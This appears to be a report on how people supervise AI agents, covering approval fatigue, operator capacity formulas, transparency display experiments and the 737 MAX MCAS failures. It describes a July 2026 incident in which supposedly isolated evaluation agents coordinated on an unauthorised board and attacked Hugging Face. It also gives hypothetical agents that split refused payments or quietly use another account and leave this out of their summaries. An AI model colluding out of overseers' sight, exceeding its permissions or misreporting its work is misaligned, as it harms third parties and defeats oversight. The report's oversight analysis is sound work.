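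But it would go wrong if it assumed that the clerk still caught 80 per cent. Reliability also tempts a company to trust the agent with more. If it lets the better agent make payments that are five times as large, the expected loss from bad payments becomes slightly higher than it was with the worse agent. (These catch rates are invented. Real ones would have to come from a test of the clerk and the agent together.)

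### How people supervise agents in practice

Software developers were among the first to work with AI agents every day, so most of the evidence comes from them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before a task, planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

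Most developers never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did usually only skimmed it. Instead, they noticed indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers watched so little because they split their work into small pieces that the agent finished quickly. Skimming may be sensible for a two-minute task, but it would be much riskier with an agent that works for hours, because the agent can build a long series of steps on an early mistake.

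Intervening partway through a task was also difficult. One developer said that an agent would not get back on track after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start over. An operator in that position has little reason to watch for early errors, because catching one early saves less work than it would if the agent could recover.

The developers discussed reviewing the result more than any other kind of oversight, and they found it hard. They knew agent-written code less well than their own, and there was a lot of it. When they asked for a fix, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts. Some coped by assuming that the agent had done what its plan described, or that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time, but a plan describes only what the agent intended to do, and a test catches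 only the errors its author thought of.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same large company as the researchers, and all 17 were heavy users. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to find oversight harder, which seems likely, but they didn't interview any.

People doing everyday tasks on the web supervise in different ways. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each completed 20 tasks with an agent, such as finding a flight within a budget. Half the tasks were the same for everyone, and participants chose the rest. On the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person took 1.6. People took fewer steps on the tasks they had chosen, about 0.9 compared with the agent's 6.1.

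Participants stepped in when the agent made an error or got stuck, when it ignored a preference, and when a page was too complicated for it. Some of these preferences were not in the instructions. Participants who wanted a particular brand of toothpaste did not realise they had left it out until they saw the agent choosing another. If the agent had acted alone and reported afterwards, they would have found out only after it had bought the wrong brand.

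Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how often they stepped in, how much they did, when they did it, and whether they gave control back:

- Hands-off users rarely stepped in at all.
- Takeover users stepped in late and then usually finished the task themselves.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and traded control back and forth with the agent.
- Collaborative users stepped in earlier, for short corrections, and consistently gave control back.

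The study had only 20 participants, so the groups are rough. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the error rate is out of date. Designers still face a problem, because two people using the same agent with the same settings may supervise it very differently. For example, a veto that works for a hands-on user does little for a hands-off one.

### Why routine approval stops being a check

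Many companies rely on approval requests because they seem to keep a person in charge of every step. In *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) used 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people to study how software practitioners answer these requests. Practitioners said they considered how risky an action was, how far its effects reached, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access than access to sensitive data or permission to delete things. Time pressure and trust also affected how closely they checked requests.

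These are people's own accounts of their behaviour. An experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, was less reassuring. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Participants either approved actions one by one, left the review to another AI model, or wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The written rules blocked less overreach than the other two methods. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running.

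Suppose an operator receives 200 requests a day, and one in 2,000 is harmful. She will see about one harmful request every two working weeks. Reviewing each request for half a minute takes her 100 minutes a day, or nearly 17 hours over those two weeks. Reviewing each for five seconds takes about 17 minutes a day. On almost every day both methods give the same result, and if she uses the quick one, her colleagues will notice only that she is faster.

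She also gets poor feedback. Rejecting a request holds up the work immediately, so she notices when a rejection was needless, but a wrong approval may cause damage weeks later, somewhere she never looks. After hundreds of harmless approvals, she comes to expect that requests are harmless, and people are known to pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Eventually she clicks "approve" as a routine step in starting the agent.

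Even an attentive operator may not have enough information to judge a request, which usually shows the command the agent wants to run. She also needs to know what the command will change, whether anyone can undo it, and how it serves the task. Salerno and colleagues recommend making consequences and reversibility clearer. They also want tools to distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. If the clerk refuses a payment because the supplier looks fraudulent, she does not want the agent to split it into two smaller payments and ask again.

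Some tools use an operator's earlier approvals to learn when to stop asking for permission. This is risky because the operator may have approved out of fatigue. An operator who clicked "yes" 300 times without reading has not shown that she is happy for the agent to take the same action without asking. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

Guo and colleagues tried a related idea, training models to predict when a person would step in so that the agent could pause at those points. The trained models predicted this 61 to 63 per cent more accurately than the untrained ones, and in a user study people rated agents with such a model 36.8 per cent more useful. Pausing at the predicted points should reduce needless interruptions. But the models learn when people do step in, which can differ from when they should. If users overlook a certain kind of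 mistake, the model learns not to pause for it. The training data also excluded hands-off users, who might most need a well-timed question.

Reducing the number of approval requests would help more than wording them better. A company could require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, and let the agent carry out the rest within fixed limits. An operator who sees four requests a day can spend five minutes on each. Someone has to decide which actions need approval, though, and Yan's participants did not write good rules for themselves. The goal-directed task analysis described earlier could help. If the agent decides when to ask instead, the operator depends on it to detect when it is likely to be wrong.

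When the system asks for confirmation also matters. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming once at the end. A question halfway through can keep the remaining work from being wasted, and the operator has fewer steps to reconstruct.

### How many systems one person can supervise

Once a company has chosen an arrangement, it needs to decide how many agents to give each operator. Robotics researchers call this number fan-out and estimate it with a simple formula that uses two quantities. Neglect time, *N*, is how long a system can run unattended before its work is no longer acceptable. Interaction time, *I*, is how long the operator takes to deal with the system when it needs attention.

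While one system runs unattended for *N* minutes, she can deal with *N* / *I* other systems. Adding the one that is running gives the total, *K*:

*K* = *N* / *I* + 1

If each system can run for 12 minutes without attention (its neglect time) and then needs 3 minutes of the operator's time (its interaction time), one operator can supervise up to 12 / 3 + 1 = 5 systems. Each system needs her for 3 minutes in every 15, so five systems keep her busy for all 15.

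The formula assumes that she starts on each system the moment it needs her. Mary Cummings and colleagues, who studied people controlling several unmanned aircraft, added the time that a system spends waiting. Part of this wait arises because the operator has lost awareness: she doesn't notice that the system needs her, or has to work out what it has been doing. If *W* is the waiting time, then:

*K* = *N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1

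If lost awareness adds 3 minutes of waiting per system, the number of systems the operator can supervise falls from five to 12 / (3 + 3) + 1 = 3. The formula counts the whole wait as time in which she can't help another system. That is reasonable if she spends the wait reading back through a log, but too pessimistic if the system is waiting only because she is busy with another one.

Raising the degree of automation lengthens both neglect time and the time the operator needs to catch up, which have opposite effects on capacity. Suppose the company doubles neglect time to 24 minutes by letting each agent work alone for longer. The operator then knows less about what each agent has been doing when she returns to it, and needs 9 minutes to catch up instead of 3. Her capacity is 24 / (3 + 9) + 1 = 3 systems, the same as before, but each agent has twice as long to go wrong. If she could catch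 up in 5 minutes, she could supervise four systems.

Interaction time also varies from one correction to the next. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had to review everything again after each fix. If a correction takes 3 minutes and half of them need a second round of another 3 minutes, the average is 4.5 minutes. Without any waiting, 12 / 4.5 + 1 gives 3.7, so she can supervise three systems rather than five.

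An operator at full capacity also has no time to absorb delays. If one of her five systems needs 9 minutes instead of 3, she gets to the next one 6 minutes late, and the others are delayed too. Several agents may also fail together because they use the same model or depend on the same service. In the original example, a company that wants her to be busy no more than two-thirds of the time should give her three systems, even without waiting time.

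Neglect time is the hardest quantity to measure for an AI agent. It is how long the agent can go before the harm it does becomes unacceptable, rather than how long until it stops and asks for help, because an agent can do harm without stopping. Neglect time could be all afternoon for an agent that drafts replies for someone to send, but a few seconds for one that can delete customer records. In the second case, the formula gives barely more than one system per person unless technical limits prevent the deletion.

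Recorded data can mislead in the same way. On the shared tasks in Guo and colleagues' study, the agent's steps took 93 seconds on average and the person's took 24. Dividing 93 by 24 and adding one suggests that one person could supervise almost five agents. But the people in the study could watch the agent while it worked, and some stepped in because of what they saw. Nobody measured what would have happened if they had been looking at four other agents.

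### July 2026: about 1,200 agents

The capacity formula assumes that the operator knows how many systems she supervises and that they work separately. That assumption failed badly in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Richard and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure of the incident as one sign that the testing of advanced AI is still largely improvised.

OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation when, between 11 and 13 July, some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

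Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

METR could count the messages afterwards, so a record existed. But anyone who believed the agents were isolated had little reason to look for messages between them, much as the pilot at Bangalore had no reason to look for a mode change. An operator who opened one agent's log could have seen that agent's actions without realising that hundreds of others were working toward the same target.

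No operator could have followed the 1,200 agents one at a time. If each agent needed three minutes of attention, one person would need about 60 hours to check them all, even with no time lost to waiting. Every agent would have to be safe to leave alone for that long, and the attack was over within three days.

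## Designing the display

An operator who supervises five agents and can give each one three minutes in every fifteen doesn't have time to read their logs. When she turns to an agent, she has to find out what it has done since she last looked and what it is about to do, then decide whether to step in. How quickly she can do this depends on what the display shows her and what she has to look up.

### The SAT model

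Many experiments on this question use the SAT model from the US Army Research Laboratory, set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The model sorts the information an agent can give its operator into three levels, based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers the agent's reasons for those actions and the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these forecasts are.

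Suppose the server-maintenance agent from the earlier example is about to restart a database at lunchtime. The service operator's screen could show the following:

| SAT level | On the screen |
| --- | --- |
| 1: goals and actions | Goal: patch all 600 servers by 6 p.m. Now: patching order database 2. Next: restart it at 12:40. |
| 2: reasons and constraints | The patch takes effect only after a restart. Waiting until tonight would miss the deadline. The agent cannot see customer traffic. |
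| 3: outcomes and uncertainty | Expected length of the restart: 4 minutes, though 3 of the last 20 took more than half an hour. The agent assumes that order database 1 will take over meanwhile. If it does not, customers cannot place orders. |

With level 1 alone, the operator has to remember that lunchtime is busy. Level 2 shows her that the agent did not account for customers. Level 3 gives her an assumption she can test in a minute by checking whether order database 1 is healthy.

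The SAT levels do not match Endsley's exactly, because they describe what is on the screen and Endsley's describe what the operator knows. The planned restart is level 1 information in the SAT model, but the operator uses it for Endsley's level 3, projecting what comes next. Endsley's levels also build on each other, while Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate kinds of information. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

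Chen and colleagues wanted a more transparent display to help the operator accept an agent's recommendations when they are right and reject them when they are wrong, which this section calls correct use. They did not expect the display to increase trust, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. The operator can fail by accepting a wrong recommendation, rejecting a right one, or replacing a wrong one with something equally wrong. A display that raises trust scores without improving correct use may therefore do harm.

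Researchers expected the operator's workload to rise because she has more to read. The system can offset part of this increase by doing calculations she would otherwise do in her head, such as the chance that a plan will succeed.

### Choosing between plans

In the IMPACT project, funded by the US Department of Defense, an agent plans missions for groups of unmanned vehicles and a person chooses which plan to use. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews two laboratory studies from the project.

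In the earlier study, by Mercado and colleagues, college students chose between two plans after the agent had recommended one of them. They had to consider the vehicles' speed and equipment, the commander's wishes and incoming intelligence messages. The researchers compared three displays:

- the basic plan
- the plan with the agent's reasons, in a text box and a pie chart
- the plan with reasons and uncertainty, which appeared as faded chart segments, faded vehicle icons and sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed"

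Students performed best with the fullest display. They did not take longer to decide or report a higher workload.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a critical review for Australia's defence science agency, reports how often students accepted an agent's correct recommendations. They accepted 87 per cent when the display included the agent's reasons, about 11 points more than when it showed only the basic plan. Adding uncertainty raised the rate to 89 per cent, which was not a significant improvement. The reasons therefore accounted for nearly all of the increase in students' acceptance of good advice.

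Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different display and separated forecasts from uncertainty information. Students again performed best when they could see everything, and their workload did not rise, but this time they took significantly longer to decide. Bhaskara notes that the version of the study she reviewed did not report the statistics behind the acceptance rates, so it is unclear how much the uncertainty information contributed.

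An extra ten seconds per decision would matter little to an operator who makes four decisions a day, but would add up to 33 minutes for one who answers 200 requests.

According to Bhaskara, neither IMPACT study measured situation awareness. The studies are evidence that people choose better plans when they can see the reasons, but don't show whether people also know more about what the vehicles are doing.

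### Watching a robot

A second group of experiments did ask people what they knew. The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robot that travels with infantry soldiers. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 students watch it move along a route on a map and answer questions about it. They divided the students into three groups of 15:

- **Status group:** four icons showed the condition of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications.
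- **Reasons group:** the map also showed zones that could harm or help the robot, such as rough ground or an area with radio jamming.
- **Projection group:** the display added the expected condition of the robot at the end of the route, and faded the zones that were uncertain.

When asked why the robot's condition had got worse, the status group scored 31 per cent, the reasons group 86 per cent and the projection group 79 per cent. Boyce and colleagues considered this comparison unfair because the status group had no zones on its map, so "I don't know" was the right answer for them. They left out such questions when they compared all three groups.

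On the four remaining questions, the groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent. An overall test showed a significant difference among the groups (p = 0.014), but no comparison between particular groups was significant, and the study's abstract reports no significant differences in awareness. The reasons and projection groups also did not differ on a longer set of six questions.

This is weak evidence that the added information did nothing. The questions that all three groups could answer included which icons were green and which had last changed, and a map of hazards doesn't help with those. No question was directly about the robot's future condition, so the study could hardly have detected a benefit from showing projections.

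A later Squad Member study, also described in the 2018 review, did test how well people could predict the robot's future state. Each participant used four displays in varying order while also watching for threats. Participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when the display included projections than when it showed only status and reasons, but they were no better at the basic facts. Adding uncertainty information brought no further improvement. The effect was modest: the choice of display accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in comprehension scores.

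Operators' predictions presumably improved partly because they could read the answer off the screen. That is still useful, because the answer is there when they need it.

### When another detail makes things worse

The most detailed experiments used RoboLeader, an agent that recommends route changes for a military convoy. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two of them, with 60 participants each. Participants guided three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats and reading messages from their commander. Over three missions, RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, 12 of them right and 6 wrong. The commander's messages contained the information participants needed to tell which suggestions were right.

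One group in each experiment saw only the recommendation. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead. The third group saw both, along with how long ago RoboLeader had received the information, for example one hour.

In the first experiment, participants knew about hazards on the current route but not on the alternative. In the second, they could see hazards on both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons were longer because they explained how it had weighed each hazard.

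| Average number of errors | No reason | Reason | Reason and its age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **One route visible:** wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| **One route visible:** right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| **Both routes visible:** wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| **Both routes visible:** right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |

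When participants could see hazards on only one route, showing them the reason for a suggestion cut the number of wrong suggestions they accepted by almost two-thirds. A participant who read "dense fog" as the reason could check whether the commander had reported that the fog had cleared. Of the eight participants who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six were in the group that saw no reasons.

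Adding the age of the information undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think it made the message ambiguous, so participants deferred to the agent. That is plausible, since participants could not tell from the message whether an hour-old fog report was still worth acting on. But they did not measure ambiguity, and showing the age may have had this effect only because it was not useful to participants.

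When participants could see both routes, the differences between the groups were not significant. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than in the other experiment, even without reasons, but they also rejected more right ones. In total they made slightly fewer correct decisions. Information about the world apparently made them more sceptical of the agent without making them better at telling when it was wrong. (The two experiments used different people and different messages, so the comparison is rough.)

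An operator can be well informed about a situation and still fail to check the agent's advice. In the one-route experiment, participants who saw the age of the information scored highest on questions about their surroundings, and scores for predicting what would happen next rose with each addition to the message. Yet the participants who saw the information's age accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those who saw the reason alone. Wright and colleagues suspect that they watched their surroundings more closely and the routes less closely.

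Trust was also a poor guide to how well participants used RoboLeader. In the one-route experiment, they trusted it least when they saw only the reason, which was when they used it best. This fits Chen and colleagues' warning against treating trust as a goal.

### Which benefits recur

The results look more consistent when each outcome has its own column:

| Study | Correct use | Awareness | Workload | Trust |
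| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMPACT, Mercado | Better with reasons | Not measured | No increase | Rose |
| IMPACT, Stowers | Best with uncertainty added | Not measured | No increase | Rose |
| Squad Member, 2015 | No choices to make | No clear difference | No difference | Mixed |
| Squad Member, later | No choices to make | Better with projections | No difference | Highest with projections |
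| RoboLeader, one route visible | Better with reasons, worse again with their age | Mixed | No difference | Lowest with reasons alone |
| RoboLeader, both routes visible | No clear difference | No improvement | No overall difference | No clear difference |

Showing the system's reasons is the best-supported design choice. It improved correct use in the earlier IMPACT study and in the one-route RoboLeader experiment, but had little effect when people already had plenty of information about their choices. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, a dissertation on the same two RoboLeader experiments, Wright (2016) concludes that reasons may help in that situation, "but not dramatically so".

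Workload mostly stayed the same, contrary to what Chen and colleagues expected. Helldin and colleagues found an exception, cited in the 2018 review, when people classified targets with the help of an automated system. Participants classified targets better when they could see how accurate and uncertain the system's sensors were, but they took longer and their workload rose.

There is little evidence on awareness. Bhaskara reviewed five studies and counted only one that had measured it, although Wright and colleagues' full report also contains awareness scores. Projections helped in the later Squad Member study, but the RoboLeader results are mixed.

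The effect on trust varies between studies, even for the same kind of information. Bhaskara found that trust rose in Mercado's study only when the display included uncertainty, whereas in a Squad Member study including uncertainty did not increase trust. She concludes that some transparency seems to help, that too much can hurt, and that the studies do not show how much or what kind to provide.

These experiments offer designers limited guidance. Many of the participants were students, who worked with the agent for a few hours at most, and Chen co-wrote at least three of the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about using laboratory results for control rooms also apply here. RoboLeader's reasons came from a script, so participants could take them at face value, but a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its action.

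### Displays for AI agents

Designers of AI agents have had little of this research to guide them in deciding what to show. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes two products with very different displays. Manus, a general-purpose agent, listed its planned steps, logged every action and showed a live view of its computer, with a progress checklist and a dial for replaying earlier steps. OpenAI's Operator showed a chat and a pulsing circle while it processed a request. Users could take control of either agent. Before resuming, Operator prompted them to record what they had changed.

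That request addresses a problem the original SAT model leaves out. If the service operator restarts a database by hand, the agent's plan is out of date until the agent learns of the restart. The 2018 review therefore extends the model so that the agent also receives the person's goals and reasons.

Developers have since built many tools for following agents. *AgentGUI* (2026) surveys several, including Agentflow, which draws a coding agent's work as a branching graph of the tools it has used and the sub-agents it has started. Such a graph would help an operator notice that an agent has delegated part of its task. Agentflow and a similar tool from IBM don't let operators intervene in a run, but other tools let people edit messages, change the plan or redirect the agent while it works. *AgentGUI* argues that few tools combine observing, steering and collaboration. An operator who sees a problem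 in one window and has to stop the agent in another loses time and may act too late.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five questions that an agent's interface should answer: what the agent is doing now, why it made a decision, which tools it used and with what inputs, where the user should intervene, and whether the user can undo an action. These cover the first two SAT levels well, but they leave out what the agent will do next, unless a designer reads that into the question about where to intervene. An operator with answers to all five could still learn of the restart only when it happened.

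These are descriptions of features and arguments for them, and a longer list of features does not show that operators know more.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined what people missed when agents operated websites by clicking and typing, on sites designed to manipulate their users. The reasons people failed to catch a problem included watching the agent's conversation instead of the website and being unable to see details in a reduced view of the page. The counts for these reasons are small, at two and three, but they show how a display meant to help with supervision can get in the way of it. A running commentary is easy to read and draws attention away from what the agent is changing.

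By far the most common wish among participants in the same study was for the agent to ask before deciding when it lacked critical information. Others wanted more time to judge, or wanted to see what the agent had read. Seeing what the agent read would let an operator notice a trick on the page that a summary of the agent's reasons might repeat as fact.

### What to keep on the screen

An operator can only request information if she suspects she needs it, and the pilots of Asiana flight 214 did not suspect they did. The display should therefore always show information that could correct a wrong assumption, but it can wait for her to ask before showing information that answers a question she already has.

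For the server agent, the service operator should always be able to see:

- the goal and any special instructions now in force
- what the agent is doing, and when it will next do something that nobody can undo
- how many sub-agents are running
- anything that has stopped the agent or that it cannot see
- the number of orders customers are placing, from a source other than the agent

The last item is there because the agent cannot see customer traffic and may log a restart as a success even when orders have dropped to zero.

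The command text, the inputs to each tool, the rejected alternatives and the full reasoning can stay one click away. The display should give a short reason for every action the operator may want to stop, since the evidence is best for showing reasons. She should also be able to test a change. For example, if she tries moving the restart to 8 p.m., the display could show that twelve servers would miss the deadline.

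The RoboLeader results suggest adding each further item only if the operator would know what to do differently because of it. Most people would not know what to do with "Inventory updated six days ago," but they would with "Inventory is six days old, so servers added since then will not get the patch," because it states the consequence.

An operator supervising five agents first needs an overview. It could give each agent one row, with the agent closest to an irreversible step at the top. Chen and colleagues recommend ecological interface design, which presents such information through visual properties that people take in at a glance, such as icon size or line thickness. A bar in each row that shrinks as that step approaches would let the operator compare five deadlines without reading five times of day.

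### Announcing a change of mode

Operators miss a brief signal, such as the green box around HOLD on flight 214, unless they are looking at that part of the screen, and a one-word label means little to anyone who doesn't already know the mode.

A better announcement states what changed, what caused it and what the system will now do differently. For example, when the server agent saves the note about the checkout servers, "memory updated" would be accurate but too vague to be useful. The display could show: "Instruction saved at 2 p.m. by the service operator. The agent will skip 12 checkout servers until someone deletes it." The operator on the next shift would see that 12 servers were not being patched and that the instruction had no end date.

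The display should announce a change more insistently when the operator did not make it. If she has just given an instruction, the display only needs to confirm it. If the agent, a colleague or a software update caused the change, she has no reason to expect it, so the message should stay on screen until she acknowledges it. But if every small change requires a click, she will soon click without reading, as happens with approval requests. The display should therefore require acknowledgement only for changes that she did not make and that affect what the agent may do or which tasks it will leave undone.

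Ordinary software can detect some of these changes without relying on the agent to report them, because a new model version, an edited instruction, a new note or a wider permission each leaves a record. When a sentence on a web page alters the agent's behaviour, there is no such record, so the display may only be able to flag actions that depart from the agent's plan, such as creating an account in the middle of a patching job.

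This advice is based on accidents and on studies of pilots. None of the experiments described above tested announcements of this kind, so a company would have to try the advice on its own operators.

### Showing uncertainty

Experiments on uncertainty displays have had mixed results. In both IMPACT studies, people performed best with uncertainty information, but the gain in accepting good advice was small in one study and undocumented in the other. In the later Squad Member study, uncertainty information made no difference to awareness.

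Designers have tried several ways of showing uncertainty. The Squad Member display used solid red blocks for the robot's predicted resource losses and faded blocks for further possible losses. If a hazard's location was uncertain, a larger, fainter area surrounded its icon. Stowers and colleagues used sentences that described both the uncertainty and how the agent had dealt with it. In one example, the search time was uncertain, and the agent had assumed that the missing man would be found quickly.

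Faded shapes take up little space and suit a map, where an operator compares many items. But she has to learn what they mean, and they don't show why the system's confidence is low. For a single decision, a stated assumption is probably more useful, because she may be able to check it. A warning that the restart has "medium confidence" gives her nothing to check, but if the display states that the agent assumes order database 1 will take over, she can find out whether it will.

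Showing a range helps when part of it would change the operator's decision. Suppose a restart takes between 4 and 40 minutes, and the shop can manage without the database for 10. The average might be only 8 minutes, but the operator needs to know how often a restart takes more than 10. If one in five does, she may prefer to wait until evening. For a server that nobody uses at lunchtime, the same range would only give her more to read.

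Percentages also need a source. A statement such as "Three of the last 20 restarts took more than half an hour" comes from records, and the operator can see how few cases it rests on. A figure such as "85 per cent confident" may be a number the language model produced when asked, so it is worth showing only if someone has checked the model's calibration on similar tasks.

### Summarising a long run

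Suppose the agent takes 1,400 actions overnight, and in the morning the service operator finds this summary: "Patched 118 of 120 servers. Two skipped. No errors outstanding." Every statement is true, but the summary omits that the two skipped servers are the ones most exposed to the internet. It also omits that the agent lacked permission on three of the servers it counted as successes and used a different account to patch them.

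A good summary reduces the time that the operator needs to catch up, which limits how many agents she can supervise. It does this by leaving things out, so the designer has to decide which omissions are safe. Repeated successes of the same kind can become a count, as long as the actions were harmless or easy to reverse. A retry that worked by the same method can disappear into the same count. The following should each have their own line, however long the run:

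- actions that nobody can undo
- failures, and any different method the agent tried afterwards
- changes to permissions, instructions or notes
- departures from the plan, and checks that the agent skipped
- sub-agents that are still running

With these rules, the morning summary would name the two skipped servers and the second account. It would still fit on one screen, because one line would cover the other 115 patches.

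The designer also has to decide whether an ordinary program or a language model writes the summary. An ordinary program can count patches and list permission changes directly from the log, and it will not leave one out because it seemed unimportant. A language model is better at explaining how events connect, for instance that the agent used the second account because the first had expired. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) describes a dashboard on which a language model answers questions about agents' progress and writes reports that explain the trends in a chart. This could save an operator a lot of searching. But if the model misreads the log, she is worse off than with no explanation, because she now has a reason to stop looking. If the same model also runs the agent, it may repeat the agent's misjudgments in the summary.

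A safer design would have the program produce the required lines and let the model add commentary beside them. Each line should link to the log entries it is based on, so the operator can check a claim without searching all 1,400.

The operator can also open entries at random to check that the summary describes them fairly. If it misdescribes 5 per cent of them, a random sample of 20 has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one misdescribed entry. If it misdescribes 1 per cent, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a summary with frequent errors but will usually miss a single dangerous omission.

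## Making the system's internal structure readable

When a system does something its display doesn't explain, the operator has to work out the cause from what she knows about the system's parts, what triggers each one and what each can do. Boeing 737 MAX pilots lacked that knowledge about one part because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were 737 MAXs, and a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed their noses down.

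The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed its handling when the nose points steeply into the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS so that the aircraft would meet the handling rules and feel enough like its predecessor for pilots to switch without simulator training. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that helps set the nose up or down. It responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, using only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

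The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the logic, which fits in a small table:

| State | What MCAS does | What ends the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inactive | Nothing | The pilots fly by hand with the flaps fully retracted |
| Ready | Nothing yet | The measured angle of attack exceeds a threshold that depends on speed |
| Trimming | Moves the stabiliser to push the nose down | The pilots press their trim switches, or the measured angle falls |
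| Waiting | Nothing for five seconds after the pilots' input | The measured angle is still too high, so trimming starts again |

On flight 610 the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, the crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, during which MCAS could not act. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS started again and activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. A pilot who had seen the table would have had a reason to extend the flaps and keep them extended.

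*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found no information about MCAS in the flight crew manuals or training. KNKT believed that knowing about MCAS would have improved the crew's chances. It also criticised the airline's maintenance and the crew's coordination, and found that the first officer did not know the emergency checklists well, so the crew's lack of knowledge about MCAS was one of several causes.

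Boeing deliberately left MCAS out of the crew manual. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the US aviation regulator in March 2016 to let the company delete MCAS from the manual. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would never notice it. Human factors researchers use "transparent" to mean nearly the opposite. A few hours earlier, Boeing managers had approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds, but the committee could not establish whether he knew about it. The 737 MAX's chief project engineer, who approved MCAS, told committee staff that he had not known it relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

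One crew did stop MCAS without having heard of it. On the same aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, the captain noticed that something was trimming the nose down and switched off the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off for good. He also knew from a maintenance engineer that the sensor was new, which KNKT thought had helped him. An operator can therefore sometimes manage with a general off switch, without knowing about the part that is causing the problem, if she has time to experiment. But in a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a pilot who took more than ten seconds to react to a runaway stabiliser judged the result catastrophic.

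The Ethiopian crew also appear to have switched off the electric trim. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. From the flight data, the trim appears to have been on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots' last brief inputs.

#### One fault, several alarms

Even with a list of parts, both crews would have struggled to work out what was wrong, because the wrong sensor reading had several effects. It triggered MCAS and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also made the captain's displayed airspeed and altitude differ from the first officer's, which produced two more warnings. To recognise that what looked like several failures had a single cause, the pilots would have had to know which functions shared the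 sensor.

Boeing never tested pilots on this combination. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding in a false sensor reading, so the other alarms did not go off.

The aircraft was also supposed to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed. The alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft, because the software had tied it to an optional display. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing knew this by August 2017, yet a year later Boeing issued Lion Air a manual that described a working alert. A pilot who trusted the manual would have taken the lack of an alert as evidence that the sensors agreed. An incorrect description of a system's structure can do more harm than a missing one, because it can lead the reader to rule out the true cause.

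### Modes and state diagrams

Engineers usually draw a table like the one for MCAS as a state diagram, with a box for each state and an arrow for each change, labelled with its trigger. This is the most readable kind of structure, because someone with an hour's training can find the current box and follow every arrow out of it. A diagram of the autothrottle on Asiana flight 214 would have shown the five ways out of HOLD, and that letting go of the levers was not one of them.

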